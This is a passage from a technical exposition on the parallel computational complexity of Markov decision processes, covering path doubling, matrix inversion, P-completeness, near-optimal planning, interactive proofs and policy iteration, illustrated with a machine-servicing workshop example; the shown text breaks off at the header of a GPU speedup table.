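On a single processor, other methods need much less work than computing the matrices for all lengths up to n, which takes on the order of n⁴ operations. *Discounted Deterministic Markov Decision Processes and Discounted All-Pairs Shortest Paths* (Madani, Thorup and Zwick, 2010) gives an algorithm that solves the discounted problem in time on the order of mn, where m is the total number of actions across all states. For 1,000 states with ten actions each, mn is ten million and n⁴ is a trillion.

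For the long-run average cost, the initial path does not matter, because its cost is spread over infinitely many steps. The planner needs the reachable cycle with the lowest mean cost per step. The doubling method finds the lowest-cost closed route through each state for every length up to n, and the planner divides each cost by the length. If a route repeats a state along the way, it consists of smaller cycles, at least one of which has a mean no higher than the route's. In the workshop, the three-day cycle has the lowest mean, at 8/3 per day, compared with 3 for the two-day cycle and 5 for servicing a good machine every day.

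When the rules never change, a very long finite horizon T written in binary raises a different difficulty. Doubling takes about log T rounds, or about one for each binary digit of T. A horizon with 1,000 binary digits would need about 1,000 rounds, so the time would grow in proportion to the length of the input rather than its logarithm.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis show that this problem is nevertheless in NC, because some optimal route consists of one short cycle, repeated many times, plus a remainder of at most order n² steps. Suppose the cycle with the lowest mean cost on an optimal route has length ℓ. Among any ℓ other cycles on the route, some group has a total length divisible by ℓ. Replacing that group with copies of the lowest-mean-cost cycle keeps the number of steps the same and cannot raise the cost. These replacements can continue until few other cycles remain, as long as the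 route keeps enough of them to stay connected. The machine therefore needs doubling only for routes of polynomial length, and can account for the repeated cycle with ordinary arithmetic.

Over a trillion days, for example, the owner of a good machine can complete the three-day cycle 333,333,333,333 times, at a cost of 8 each time, and run the machine once more at a cost of 1, for an optimal total of 2,666,666,666,665. When there is chance as well as choice, writing the horizon in binary makes planning far harder. Balaji and colleagues proved that this problem is EXPTIME-complete, so it requires exponential time in the worst case.

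Chance also affects how hard planning is on one processor. Littman and colleagues note that the 1987 algorithms for deterministic MDPs are strongly polynomial, meaning the number of arithmetic operations depends on the numbers of states and actions but not on how many digits the costs have. They knew of no such algorithm for MDPs in general.

### Following a fixed policy

Once the policy is fixed, only chance determines what happens next, so the MDP becomes a Markov chain. Let P be the matrix of its transition probabilities and c the list of the policy's costs in each state. If v lists the expected costs from the next step onwards, then c + Pv lists the expected costs from the current step onwards.

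Two such steps give c + P(c + Pv) = (c + Pc) + P²v. This has the same form as one step, with c + Pc in place of c and P² in place of P. One matrix and one list are therefore enough to describe a block of any number of steps, and the machine can double the block's length by squaring the matrix.

In the original workshop, a good machine wears out with probability 1/2. The policy "run when good, service when worn" costs 1 on a day when the machine is good and 5 on a day when it is worn. Over two days, the expected cost is 4 starting from a good machine and 6 from a worn one. Doubling to four days gives 8.5 and 11, and doubling again to eight days gives about 17.8 and 20.4, so three rounds again cover eight days. If the policy depends on the date, the parallel computer starts with a separate matrix for each day and multiplies neighbouring ones, as it did for shortest paths.

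For the discounted objective, the expected costs of a fixed policy satisfy v = c + γPv, a system of n linear equations. Post and Ye write the solution using a matrix inverse, which in this notation gives v = (I − γP)⁻¹c, where I is the identity matrix. The usual way to solve such a system is Gaussian elimination, which removes one variable at a time. A parallel machine can update all the remaining equations at once, but it must still eliminate the variables in sequence.

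It was unclear for several years whether any method could avoid this chain. The best parallel algorithms took about 2n steps, although the only proven lower bound was 2 log n. Csanky (1976), in *Fast Parallel Matrix Inversion Algorithms*, gave a method that takes about 2(log₂ n)² steps on roughly n⁴/2 processors. To invert a matrix A, it proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the powers A², A³, …, Aⁿ by doubling.
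2. Add up the diagonal entries of each power. These sums are the traces of the powers.
3. Use the traces to compute the coefficients of the characteristic polynomial of A. The coefficients satisfy a triangular system of equations, in which each equation adds one new unknown.
4. Combine the powers of A, using these coefficients, to obtain the inverse.

The third step can run in parallel even though each coefficient depends on the earlier ones. A triangular matrix splits into two smaller triangular blocks, which the machine can invert at the same time, and a rectangular block that takes two further multiplications. *Determinant is in NC* (Debbarma and Yeddanapudi, 2022) shows that repeating the split gives a total time on the order of (log n)². The last step uses the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, which states that every square matrix satisfies its own characteristic polynomial. If the constant term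 is not zero, rearranging the polynomial expresses the inverse as a sum of multiples of the matrix's lower powers.

In the workshop, with γ = 0.9, the matrix A = I − γP has rows (0.55, −0.45) and (−0.9, 1). Its trace is 1.55, and the trace of A² is 2.1125. The coefficients of the characteristic polynomial are −1.55 and (1.55² − 2.1125)/2 = 0.145, so A² − 1.55A + 0.145I = 0 and the inverse of A is (1.55I − A)/0.145. Multiplying the inverse by the costs 1 and 5 gives 22.4 and 25.2, the same values that value iteration and linear programming produced for this policy.

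For 1,000 states, Csanky's formula gives about 200 steps, compared with 2,000 for the earlier methods, but it requires 500 billion processors. Csanky counts each arithmetic operation as one step, however long the numbers are. This does not affect membership in NC. Debbarma and Yeddanapudi state the theorem for matrices of m-bit integers, with time bounded by a power of log(mn) and polynomially many processors. Multiplying a rational matrix by a common denominator turns it into an integer matrix.

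Solving a linear system also gives the long-run average cost of a fixed policy. If the chain can reach every state from every other, the system's unknowns are the fractions of time the chain spends in each state. Policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, can therefore do each evaluation quickly in parallel.

### The exact difficulty of policy evaluation

Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (2000), in *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*, proved that policy evaluation is complete for probabilistic logarithmic space (PL), a more precise classification than membership in NC. PL contains the yes-or-no problems for which a machine with logarithmic memory, making random choices, accepts an input with probability greater than 1/2 exactly when the answer is yes. That probability may exceed 1/2 by only a tiny amount, so running the machine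 a few times does not reliably reveal the answer. Allan Borodin, Stephen Cook and Nicholas Pippenger showed in 1983 that every problem in PL is nevertheless in NC.

Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, prove a version of the theorem for the problem of deciding whether a given plan reaches a goal with a probability above some threshold. To show that every problem in PL reduces to this one, they make each of the random machine's polynomially many configurations a state of the MDP. Transitions between states have the same probabilities as the machine's moves between the corresponding configurations, and the accepting configurations are the goals. The plan therefore reaches a goal with the same probability that the machine accepts.

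For the other direction, they express the probability of success in terms of powers of the chain's transition matrix and show that a PL machine can compare the result with the threshold. The argument also covers plans with memory, because a plan step and a world state can be combined into one state of a larger Markov chain. The size of this chain is the number of plan steps times the number of world states.

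The problem stays in NC when only a few states offer a choice. If k states offer two actions each and the rest offer one, there are 2ᵏ policies that do not depend on the time step. With 20 such states there are about a million policies, and a parallel machine can evaluate them all at once and keep the best. For the discounted objective, this is an NC method as long as k grows no faster than a constant multiple of log n.

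Restricting the planner can also make planning harder. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk consider a planner who must fix the whole sequence of actions in advance. Finding a good sequence is NP-complete even for an explicit table, so it probably has no polynomial-time algorithm. Their reduction starts from a logical formula made up of clauses. The process selects one clause at random, and the actions then assign true or false to each variable in turn. Because the sequence cannot depend on which clause was selected, it succeeds with certainty only if the assignment satisfies every clause. A planner who can see the state avoids this difficulty, and so does one in a deterministic world, where a fixed sequence is as good as any other plan.

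### Why doubling fails when chance and choice are both present

In a deterministic MDP, the planner can choose which state to reach halfway through the plan. The best first half for each midpoint does not depend on what comes later, so one number for each pair of states is enough. When outcomes are random, the planner can only influence the probabilities of the possible midpoints. The best probabilities depend on the value of continuing from each midpoint, which the second half of the plan determines.

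The original workshop shows the problem after a single day. Let g and w be the expected future costs of having a good or a worn machine tomorrow. From a good machine today, the optimal cost is

min(1 + ½g + ½w, 3 + g).

Running the machine is better if w exceeds g by less than 4, and servicing it is better if the difference is larger. The planner has to keep both expressions to combine this day with later ones. From a worn machine, the optimal cost is min(4 + w, 5 + g), so the planner has to keep two expressions there as well.

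With two days to plan, running a good machine today leads to an average of these two minimums. An average of two minimums is itself a minimum, but over more expressions:

½ min(a, b) + ½ min(c, d) = min of ½(a + c), ½(a + d), ½(b + c) and ½(b + d).

There is one expression for each way of choosing tomorrow's action in both possible states. Counting today's choice as well, the two-day plan has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 expressions. Three of them are enough to give the optimal cost from a good machine for all values of g and w:

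min(3.5 + ¼g + ¾w, 4 + ¾g + ¼w, 5 + g).

The first expression corresponds to running the machine on both days, the second to running it today and servicing it tomorrow only if it is worn, and the third to running it today and servicing it tomorrow in either condition. With g = w = 0, the minimum is 3.5, which matches the result of value iteration.

For n states with two actions each, this expansion has one piece per policy, or up to 2^(nT) pieces over T steps. Some pieces may never be the lowest, like five of the eight above, but discarding them is not known to keep the list short in general. Path doubling avoids this growth because adding a cost to a minimum leaves only one number for each pair of states, and policy evaluation avoids it because it has no minimums to expand.

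The list of the T individual steps is a short description of the T-step function, but evaluating it one step at a time is value iteration, which takes T rounds in sequence. Doubling would need a description that stays polynomially long and that a parallel machine can combine and evaluate quickly. Nobody knows one that works for every MDP.

Some special MDPs do have such a description. In linear systems with quadratic costs, adding zero-mean random disturbances that are independent of the state and action raises the expected cost by a constant and leaves the best actions unchanged. Control theorists call this certainty equivalence. The matrices that describe the deterministic system therefore still suffice when there is noise.

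The obvious form of doubling fails because the function has too many pieces to store as a list. This does not prove a lower bound on parallel time, because a cleverer representation or an entirely different method might still work. The evidence against those is that planning is P-complete.

The following table compares the four combinations of chance and choice when the input lists all n states and their transitions explicitly and the horizon T is at most polynomial in the input size. Even deterministic planning can be much harder when the input is a compact description.

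| Chance | Choice | What has to be computed | What doubling stores for a block of steps | Parallel difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Cost of the only possible route | The end state and total cost from each state | In NC |
| No | Yes | Cost of the cheapest route | The lowest cost for each pair of states, n² numbers | In NC |
| Yes | No | Expected cost of a fixed policy | n² probabilities and n expected costs | In NC; the threshold question is PL-complete |
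| Yes | Yes | Optimal expected cost | In the obvious form, up to 2^(nT) pieces with two actions per state | P-complete, so not in NC unless NC = P |

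## Near-optimal planning and the length of the horizon

Finding an exactly optimal policy is P-complete when a Markov decision process has both random transitions and a choice of actions, but a slightly worse policy is usually acceptable. When the discount factor γ is well below 1, such a policy is easy to find in parallel because rewards in the distant future hardly affect the total. As γ approaches 1, more distant rewards matter, and near-optimal planning becomes as hard to parallelise as exact planning.

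### How many rounds value iteration needs

The error bound is simplest when the planner maximises rewards between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 at every step has a total discounted value of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), so no policy can have a higher value. For γ = 0.9, this upper limit is 10.

Value iteration starts from zero. After k rounds it has found Vₖ(s), the highest expected discounted reward that any policy can collect in k steps from state s. The process continues beyond those k steps, but the later rewards are worth at most γᵏ + γᵏ⁺¹ + … = γᵏ/(1 − γ). The true optimal value V*(s) therefore satisfies

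Vₖ(s) ≤ V*(s) ≤ Vₖ(s) + γᵏ/(1 − γ).

Littman and colleagues derive a similar bound for any starting guess whose error is at most a fixed multiple of 1/(1 − γ).

For an error of at most ε, it is enough that γᵏ ≤ ε(1 − γ), or

k ≥ ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))) / ln(1/γ).

The table gives the number of rounds needed to reach an error of 0.01 and an error of 1% of the ceiling. The last column is the first count multiplied by 16, the depth of one round with 1,000 states and 10 actions.

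| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) | Rounds for an error of 0.01 | Rounds for an error of 1% of the ceiling | Depth for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 128 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 66 | 44 | 1,056 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 917 | 459 | 14,672 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 11,508 | 4,603 | 184,128 |

When γ is close to 1, ln(1/γ) is close to 1 − γ, so the number of rounds is roughly the effective horizon times a logarithm. The number of rounds grows more slowly with accuracy than with the horizon. Each further decimal digit of accuracy adds about 2.3 effective horizons, which is 22 rounds at γ = 0.9 and about 2,300 at γ = 0.999.

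Planning usually requires a policy as well as its value, and small errors in the values can lead to a poor choice of action at every step. Littman and colleagues therefore give a stopping rule. Once no state's value has changed by more than ε(1 − γ)/(2γ) in the last round, choosing the action that looks best in each state gives a policy within ε of the optimum.

Feinberg and He (2020), in *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies*, use a finer rule based on the difference between the largest and smallest changes in the states' values. Only this difference matters, because raising every value by the same amount doesn't change the ranking of the actions. For rewards between 0 and 1, their bound guarantees a policy within 0.01 of the optimum after the same 66, 917 and 11,508 rounds.

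The discount factor can overstate how long the future matters. Feinberg and He multiply it by a second factor, which measures how little the possible next states overlap when the planner takes any two actions in any two states. Suppose the process has a probability of 1/2 of jumping to one particular state at each step, whatever the planner does. The second factor is then at most 1/2, and at γ = 0.999 the bound falls from 11,508 rounds to 18. Today's action has little influence on the distant future because the process will probably have jumped several times by then. This refinement doesn't improve the bound for the workshop, where servicing a machine always makes it good and running a worn one always leaves it worn. These outcomes don't overlap, so the second factor is 1.

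Littman and colleagues also show that the number of rounds value iteration needs can grow faster than the effective horizon. In their example, the planner can incur a single cost of γ²/(1 − γ) now, or no cost now and a cost of 1 at every later step. At γ = 0.9, the single cost is 8.1 and the repeated costs have a discounted total of 9, so the single cost is better. Value iteration still selects the repeated costs for about 22 rounds. At γ = 0.999, it does so for about 6,900 rounds.

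This example is deterministic, however, so path doubling solves it in a few rounds. It shows a weakness of value iteration but does not settle whether some other method could handle long horizons quickly in every MDP.

### Short horizons and many states

The number of rounds does not depend on the number of states. More states make each round deeper, because the sums are longer, but this depth grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. With ten actions, a round takes 16 steps for a thousand states and 26 for a million. At γ = 0.9, planning to within 0.01 then has a total depth of 1,056 for a thousand states and 1,716 for a million. Raising the effective horizon from 10 to 1,000 increases the depth far more, by a factor of about 174.

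For a table of length n, the total depth is at most on the order of

log n · 1/(1 − γ) · log(1/(ε(1 − γ))),

counting each arithmetic operation as one step. If γ and ε are fixed, this is proportional to log n. It stays within a power of log n if the effective horizon does too, and ε can then shrink as fast as any fixed power of 1/n. Under these conditions, near-optimal planning is in NC.

This conclusion still holds when the length of the numbers is taken into account. Exact arithmetic would produce longer fractions in each round, but a planner that tolerates some error can round them. If rounding changes each value by at most δ per round, the accumulated error is at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + …, or δ/(1 − γ). A modest number of digits is therefore enough, and parallel machines can add and multiply such numbers quickly.

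The guarantee for near-optimal planning depends only on γ and ε, but finding an exact policy has no comparable guarantee. For policy iteration, Feinberg and He cite a bound proportional to (k/(1 − γ)) · log(1/(1 − γ)) rounds, where k is the number of state-action pairs, so the bound grows with the size of the table. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, k is 10,000. The bound is an upper limit, so policy iteration may never need that many rounds.

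### Why the exact optimum remains hard

At γ = 1/2, eight rounds are enough for an error of 0.01, even though exact planning is P-complete at this and every other discount factor. The circuit that computes the AND of 1,024 inputs one at a time shows how both can be true.

If only the first input is false, the optimal cost is 2⁻¹⁰²³ without discounting and 2⁻²⁰⁴⁶ with it. After eight rounds, value iteration gives a cost of 0, which is almost exactly right. But the answer to the circuit value problem depends on whether the cost is 0 or positive, and value iteration first gives a positive cost in round 1,024.

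A similar calculation applies to every MDP. Littman and colleagues use the fact that the optimal values solve a linear program, so they are fractions whose length is polynomial in the size of the table. If the error is small enough relative to those fractions, a near-optimal policy has to be optimal. The required ε may be as small as 2^(−p), where p is polynomial in the table's size. Both log(1/ε) and the number of rounds can then be polynomial, which is few enough rounds for P but too many for NC.

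Exact planning is hard to parallelize only because the horizon can be long. If a process stops after (log n)² steps, value iteration finds the exact optimum in (log n)² rounds, so exact planning is in NC.

### Restarting the circuit until it fails

A simple change to the circuit MDP makes its tiny probabilities large. Chatterjee and colleagues send the process from every true input back to the output gate, so it passes through the circuit again. If the process reaches a false input, it fails and stays there permanently.

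If the circuit is true, the planner can reach a true input on every pass and so never fail. If the circuit is false, each pass fails with probability at least some η > 0, whatever the planner does. The probability of failing within r passes is then at least 1 − (1 − η)ʳ, which approaches 1 as r grows. The lowest achievable probability of ever failing is therefore 0 for a true circuit and 1 for a false one.

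In the circuit (x₁ OR x₂) AND x₃ with only x₃ false, each pass fails with probability 1/2, so the probability that the process has failed after ten passes is 0.999.

Chatterjee and colleagues use the construction to prove that it is P-complete to decide whether a planner has any chance of staying safe forever. The lowest probability of failure in the construction is either 0 or 1, so estimating it with an error below 1/2 is enough to evaluate the circuit. The same holds for the long-run average cost, which is also 0 or 1 if the failed state costs 1 per step and everything else costs 0. So without a discount, a rough estimate is as hard to compute in parallel as the exact answer.

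The construction also works with a discount factor extremely close to 1. Suppose the circuit has k gates and inputs, and no route passes through more than m AND gates, so that η is at least 2⁻ᵐ. A false circuit then fails after at most k · 2ᵐ steps on average. If 1 − γ = 2⁻ᵐ/(4k), the discounted cost of a false circuit is at least three quarters of the maximum, 1/(1 − γ), while the cost of a true circuit is 0. A table can specify a γ this close to 1 because 1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, for example, takes only about 1,000 binary digits to write, even though its effective horizon is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps.

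Such a horizon is too long to matter to any real planner. The long chain of AND gates has η = 2⁻¹⁰²³, so the process would almost certainly pass through the circuit for longer than the age of the universe before it failed. The process fails sooner when every route has few AND gates, but those circuits are easy to evaluate in parallel. If the number of AND gates on any route is at most proportional to log n, a machine can evaluate the circuit in a number of stages proportional to log n by treating each stretch of OR gates as a route-finding problem. The restart argument therefore does not show whether approximation is hard when the horizon is polynomial in the size of the table.

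### A proof system as a decision process

The answer for polynomial horizons comes from interactive proofs, in which two machines, a prover and a verifier, exchange messages. The prover has unlimited computing power and tries to convince the verifier that a statement is true, such as that a given circuit outputs true. The verifier has little computing power and cannot assume the prover is honest, so it uses random coin flips to choose its questions, then accepts or rejects. In a good proof system, an honest prover can make the verifier accept a true statement, and no prover has much chance of making it accept a false one.

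Condon, in *The Complexity of Space Bounded Interactive Proof Systems*, surveys the case in which the verifier's memory is only logarithmic in the length of the input. If the verifier reveals every coin flip to the prover, the whole exchange is an MDP:

- Each state is a configuration of the verifier, meaning the contents of its memory, the place it is reading in the input and its position in its program.
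- When the verifier waits for a message, the prover chooses the next state. The best probability of acceptance is the larger of the two that follow.
- When the verifier flips a coin, chance chooses the next state. The probability of acceptance is the average of the two that follow.
- Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection 0.

The prover acts as the planner, and the optimal value is the highest probability with which any prover can make the verifier accept. The maximum over actions and the average over outcomes correspond to the OR and AND gates of the circuit reduction, respectively.

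Logarithmic memory keeps the number of states polynomial. A memory of 20 bits has about a million possible contents, so with an input of 1,000 symbols there are about a billion combinations of memory contents and reading position for each position in the program. Because a planner can compute the optimal value with a linear program, Condon concludes that everything such a verifier can decide is in P.

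This works only if the coins are public. Condon illustrates the power of hidden coins with Cynthia Dwork and Larry Stockmeyer's proof that a string reads the same backwards. The prover sends the string repeatedly. Each time, the verifier secretly flips a coin to choose whether to compare the message with the input read forwards or backwards. If the input is not a palindrome, any message fails at least one of the two comparisons, so the prover fails at least half the time. A prover that saw the coin could send whichever string would pass.

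In MDP terms, hidden coins mean that the planner cannot see the state, which makes planning much harder. Condon reports that a verifier with hidden coins, logarithmic memory and polynomial time can check everything computable with polynomial memory, a class thought to be far larger than P.

Condon had shown that public coins are enough to verify everything in P if the verifier may take exponential time on average, but this has the same drawback as the restart argument. The survey lists as open whether they are enough when the verifier is limited to polynomial time. Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund had found public-coin proofs with polynomial-time verifiers for every problem in NC, and for all of P if the memory could grow slightly faster than log n.

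Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum settled the question in *Delegating Computation* (2017), the full version of a 2008 conference paper. They proved that every problem in P has a public-coin proof whose verifier uses polynomial time and logarithmic memory. The verifier accepts a true statement with probability 1 if the prover is honest, and accepts a false one with probability at most 1/2 whatever the prover does.

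### How a random check finds a single error

In the circuit MDP, random transitions rarely lead to the one false input among 1,024. The proof by Goldwasser and colleagues avoids this problem by encoding the gates' values so that one wrong value changes the code almost everywhere. The encoding works because two different polynomials in one variable, both of degree at most 3, agree at no more than three points. If a prover sends the wrong polynomial and the verifier tests it at one of 1,024 points chosen at random, the verifier misses the error with probability at most 3/1,024.

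The verifier works through the circuit one layer at a time:

1. The circuit's gates form layers, each of which takes its inputs from the layer before it. A polynomial in several variables encodes the values in each layer.
2. The prover makes a claim about the output, which is a claim about one point of the last layer's polynomial.
3. That point is a weighted sum over many gates, and each gate depends on two gates in the layer below. The verifier cannot compute the sum itself. It asks the prover for a series of one-variable polynomials instead, checks that each agrees with the previous claim, and picks a random point at which to continue.
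4. After these checks, only a claim about one point of the polynomial for the layer below remains. The verifier forgets the previous claim and repeats the procedure.
5. At the bottom, the verifier computes one point of the input's polynomial and compares it with the prover's last claim.

If the first claim is false, a dishonest prover can succeed only if one of the random points happens to make a false claim lead to a true one. The verifier needs to store only the current claim and a few random numbers, so its memory can be logarithmic. It can check how the gates are connected through another exchange of the same kind, without storing the circuit.

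### Polynomial horizons

The following result comes from combining Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem with Condon's translation into MDPs. Neither source states the result, and Goldwasser and colleagues do not discuss planning.

For any problem in P and any input x, a translator with logarithmic memory can list the verifier's configurations on x and the possible next states of each, producing an explicit table of polynomial size. The resulting decision process stops after at most T steps, where T is the polynomial limit on the verifier's running time. The only reward is 1 for acceptance. The optimal expected reward is 1 if the answer for x is yes and at most 1/2 if it is no.

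The translator can widen this gap by having the verifier run the proof ten times in a row and accept only if every run succeeds. The optimal value for a "yes" is still 1, but for a "no" it is now at most 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001. The extra runs require a counter and ten times as many steps. An estimate with an error of at most 0.49 is then enough to answer the original question. Estimating the optimal value of an MDP is therefore P-hard even with a polynomial horizon, which means every problem in P reduces to it.

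Discounting does not help if γ is close enough to 1. Suppose the ten runs take at most T steps and γ = 1 − 1/(10T), so that the effective horizon is 10T. A reward of 1 within T steps is still worth at least 0.9 at the start. The optimal value is then either at least 0.9 or at most 0.001, so an estimate within 0.4 is accurate enough to distinguish the two cases.

If the accepting state instead paid 1 at every step forever, the optimal value would be either at least 90% or at most about 0.1% of the ceiling. An estimate with an error of 40% of the ceiling would then decide the question, so the argument does not depend on an absolute error of 0.4, which might seem strict when values can be as large as 10T.

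The problem remains P-hard even when the horizon T is limited to any fixed positive power of the number of states N, however small, such as N^0.01. This is because the reduction can add states that the process never reaches, which lengthens the table without lengthening the process. The two results leave open only horizons that grow faster than every power of log N but more slowly than every power of N.

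The main theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues gives a closer link between horizon and serial time. It applies to circuits of polynomial size and depth d that a machine with logarithmic memory can write down. The verifier's time is polynomial in d and log n, apart from the final check against the input. In an MDP, the translator can do this check in advance for every state, because evaluating the input's polynomial at one point takes only logarithmic memory.

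Evaluating a circuit of depth d therefore reduces to estimating the value of an MDP whose horizon is polynomial in d and log n. (This too is a derivation.) Conversely, value iteration estimates the value over H steps with a depth of about H log n. The horizon of an MDP therefore measures, up to a polynomial, how many sequential steps near-optimal planning needs. That polynomial gap can be large in practice, so the argument does not show that planning over 1,000 steps takes 1,000 rounds, or even 100.

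### Approximating linear programs

Discounted planning is a special case of linear programming, where approximation has been studied for longer. Dobkin, Lipton and Reiss, and later Maria Serna in 1991, showed that even approximate linear programming is P-complete.

Kalai, Raz and Regev, in *On the Space Complexity of Linear Programming with Preprocessing*, write out the reduction. Each wire i of the circuit has a variable xᵢ between 0 and 1, and each input wire has its value fixed at 0 or 1. The gates become constraints:

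- If wire i carries NOT j, then xᵢ = 1 − xⱼ.
- If wire i carries j AND k, then xᵢ ≤ xⱼ, xᵢ ≤ xₖ and xᵢ ≥ xⱼ + xₖ − 1.

For instance, if xⱼ = 1 and xₖ = 0, the AND constraints force xᵢ to be 0. Only the true values of the wires satisfy all the constraints. The program maximises the variable for the output wire, so its answer is 1 or 0, and any estimate with an error below 1/2 is enough to determine the circuit's output.

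Unlike in the circuit MDP, the gap in the linear program does not shrink as the circuit gets deeper. A linear program can subtract one variable from another, and it can add two without averaging them. In an MDP, the value of a state depends on later values only through averages, which discounting then reduces. A difference between two later values therefore never produces a larger difference at the start, and it usually produces a smaller one.

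Kalai and colleagues also point out that a small gap is easy to magnify in a general linear program. If the answer is either 1 or 1 − ε, subtracting 1 − ε from the objective and dividing by ε changes the possible answers to 1 and 0. The same step in an MDP would require rewards as large as 1/ε, but each reward can be at most 1.

Linear programs without negative numbers are easy to approximate in parallel. A bakery faces such a program when it divides its flour and butter among several kinds of bread to maximise revenue, since each bread uses a non-negative amount of each ingredient. *A parallel approximation algorithm for positive linear programming* (Luby and Nisan, 1993) gives a method that takes time polynomial in the logarithm of the input size, with a number of processors that grows linearly. Solving these programs exactly is still P-complete, so they show the same contrast between exact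 and approximate solution as MDPs with a short effective horizon.

| Problem | Exact solution | Approximate solution |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programs in general | P-complete | P-complete |
| Linear programs without negative numbers | P-complete | In NC |
| Discounted MDPs, effective horizon at most a power of log n | P-complete | In NC |
| Discounted MDPs, effective horizon polynomial in n | P-complete | P-hard, by the derivation from interactive proofs |

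Luby and Nisan's method does not extend to MDPs with long horizons, because the linear programs for MDPs contain negative coefficients. Littman and colleagues describe a form of the program whose variables are the discounted numbers of times the process takes each action in each state. The variables and rewards are never negative, but for each state, the visits minus the discounted arrivals from other states must equal the number of starts there, and the subtraction makes some coefficients negative. In the workshop with γ = 0.9, each service of a worn machine adds 0.9 of a discounted visit to the good state the next day. Each visit leads to others, and this chain is long when γ is close to 1.

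Kalai and colleagues study linear programs of this mixed type, in which the variables and the objective's coefficients are non-negative but the constraints may contain negative numbers. They show that approximation is also hard for these programs, even when the constraints are fixed in advance and only the objective varies. Their reduction uses somewhat more than logarithmic memory and can produce programs of more than polynomial size, so the result is weaker than P-completeness in the usual sense. Like the derivation for MDPs, the reduction uses interactive proofs to create a large gap, here with several provers.

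## How much speedup P-completeness leaves possible

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) states in its abstract that the planning problems "most likely cannot be solved by highly parallel algorithms", meaning NC algorithms. The theorem still leaves room for parallel speedup from algorithms outside NC, such as value iteration. For N states, N steps and a few actions per state, value iteration does on the order of N³ operations at a depth of about N log N, which allows a speedup of about 100,000 when N = 1,000.

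### Work, depth and the number of processors

Brent's theorem bounds the running time on P processors by about W/P + D, for work W and depth D. To prove this, we sort the operations into D levels so that each operation needs results only from earlier levels. P processors finish a level of w operations in at most w/P + 1 steps, where the extra step allows for a last batch too small to occupy every processor. Adding up the levels gives W/P + D.

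Every schedule takes at least W/P time and at least D time, so the bound is at most twice the best possible time. The speedup over one processor cannot exceed W/D, and W/D processors are enough to achieve at least half of that.

Suppose two MDPs each have ten actions per state and ten possible next states per action. The first has a million states and a horizon of 1,000 steps, and the second has 1,000 states and a horizon of a million steps. Value iteration does about 10¹¹ operations on each, counting a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one. Each round has a depth of nine in both cases: one step for the multiplications, four to add up ten products and the immediate cost, and four to find the smallest of ten results. The total depth is 9,000 for the first problem and nine million for the second.

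| Processors | Steps, million states | Speedup | Steps, million-step horizon | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 million | 1,000 | 109 million | 917 |
| 1 million | 109,000 | 917,000 | 9.1 million | 11,000 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 10 million | 9.0 million | 11,100 |
| Unlimited | 9,000 | 11 million | 9 million | 11,100 |

A thousand processors speed up both problems almost equally. With a million, the speedup on the second problem is close to its limit, while many more processors would still speed up the first.

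The number of rounds does not affect the maximum speedup, because it multiplies the work and the depth equally. If the first problem also had a horizon of a million steps, value iteration could still run about eleven million times faster than on one processor, but it would take at least nine million parallel steps instead of 9,000. A longer horizon therefore raises the minimum running time, while more states let value iteration use more processors.

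These limits apply to value iteration. Another method may have a smaller depth, as path doubling does for deterministic MDPs.

### Policy iteration

Ronald Howard's policy iteration, from 1960, usually needs far fewer rounds than value iteration. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the faster method. Each round has two stages:

1. Compute the expected cost of the current policy from every state, by solving a system of linear equations.
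2. In each state, switch to the action that looks best if those costs apply from the next step onwards. Stop if no action changes.

In the workshop with γ = 0.9, suppose the owner starts with the policy of never servicing the machine.

| Round | When good | When worn | Cost from good | Cost from worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run | Run | 34.5 | 40 |
| 2 | Service | Service | 30 | 32 |
| 3 | Run | Service | 22.4 | 25.2 |

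Under the first policy, a worn machine costs so much that servicing looks better in both states. Under the second, the owner services worn machines, so wear matters less and running a good machine is again the better choice. The third policy is optimal, so it doesn't change after that.

Both stages of a round are in NC. With Csanky's method for the linear equations, a round for 1,000 states and ten actions takes about 216 parallel steps. Twenty rounds would take about 4,300, compared with 184,128 for value iteration at γ = 0.999 with an error of 0.01. Csanky's method needs an enormous number of processors, so practical solvers solve the equations iteratively instead, which adds smaller sequential steps to each round.

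Each round of policy iteration is in NC, so the method's serial running time depends on the number of rounds. If a fixed power of log n rounds were always enough, exact planning would be in NC, and NC would equal P. The known upper bounds on the number of rounds grow with the size of the table, and Mustafin, Pakharev and colleagues (2025) write in *Geometric Re-Analysis of Classical MDP Solving Algorithms* that a significant gap remains in what is known about the method's convergence. In practice, policy iteration often needs few rounds. Gargiani, Sieber and colleagues (2025) report in *Inside madupite* that their variant usually takes fewer than 20, although balancing an inverted pendulum took about 130.

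*The Complexity of the Simplex Method* gives evidence against a general shortcut for jumping ahead to the policy where the rounds end. The simplex method solves linear programs by moving from one candidate solution to a better one. On the linear program of an MDP, this amounts to policy iteration that changes one state's action at a time. Finding the solution that the simplex method reaches under Dantzig's rule, a standard way to choose the next move, is PSPACE-complete. It is therefore as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory, and probably much harder than solving the linear program itself.

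The result concerns a particular sequence of moves, and a problem can be easy to parallelise even if one algorithm for it is not. Greenlaw and colleagues give the example of Gaussian elimination with partial pivoting, which swaps rows to keep rounding errors small. Predicting its pivots is P-complete, but Csanky's method solves the same linear equations in NC.

### Measured speedups

*GPU-Accelerated Dynamic Programming for Multistage Stochastic Energy Storage Arbitrage* (2025) compares an ordinary processor (CPU) with a graphics processor (GPU), which has thousands of simpler cores. The task is to plan when to buy and sell stored electricity over a leap year, using 200 sampled prices for each of 8,784 hours.

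| States | Actions | CPU seconds | GPU seconds | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
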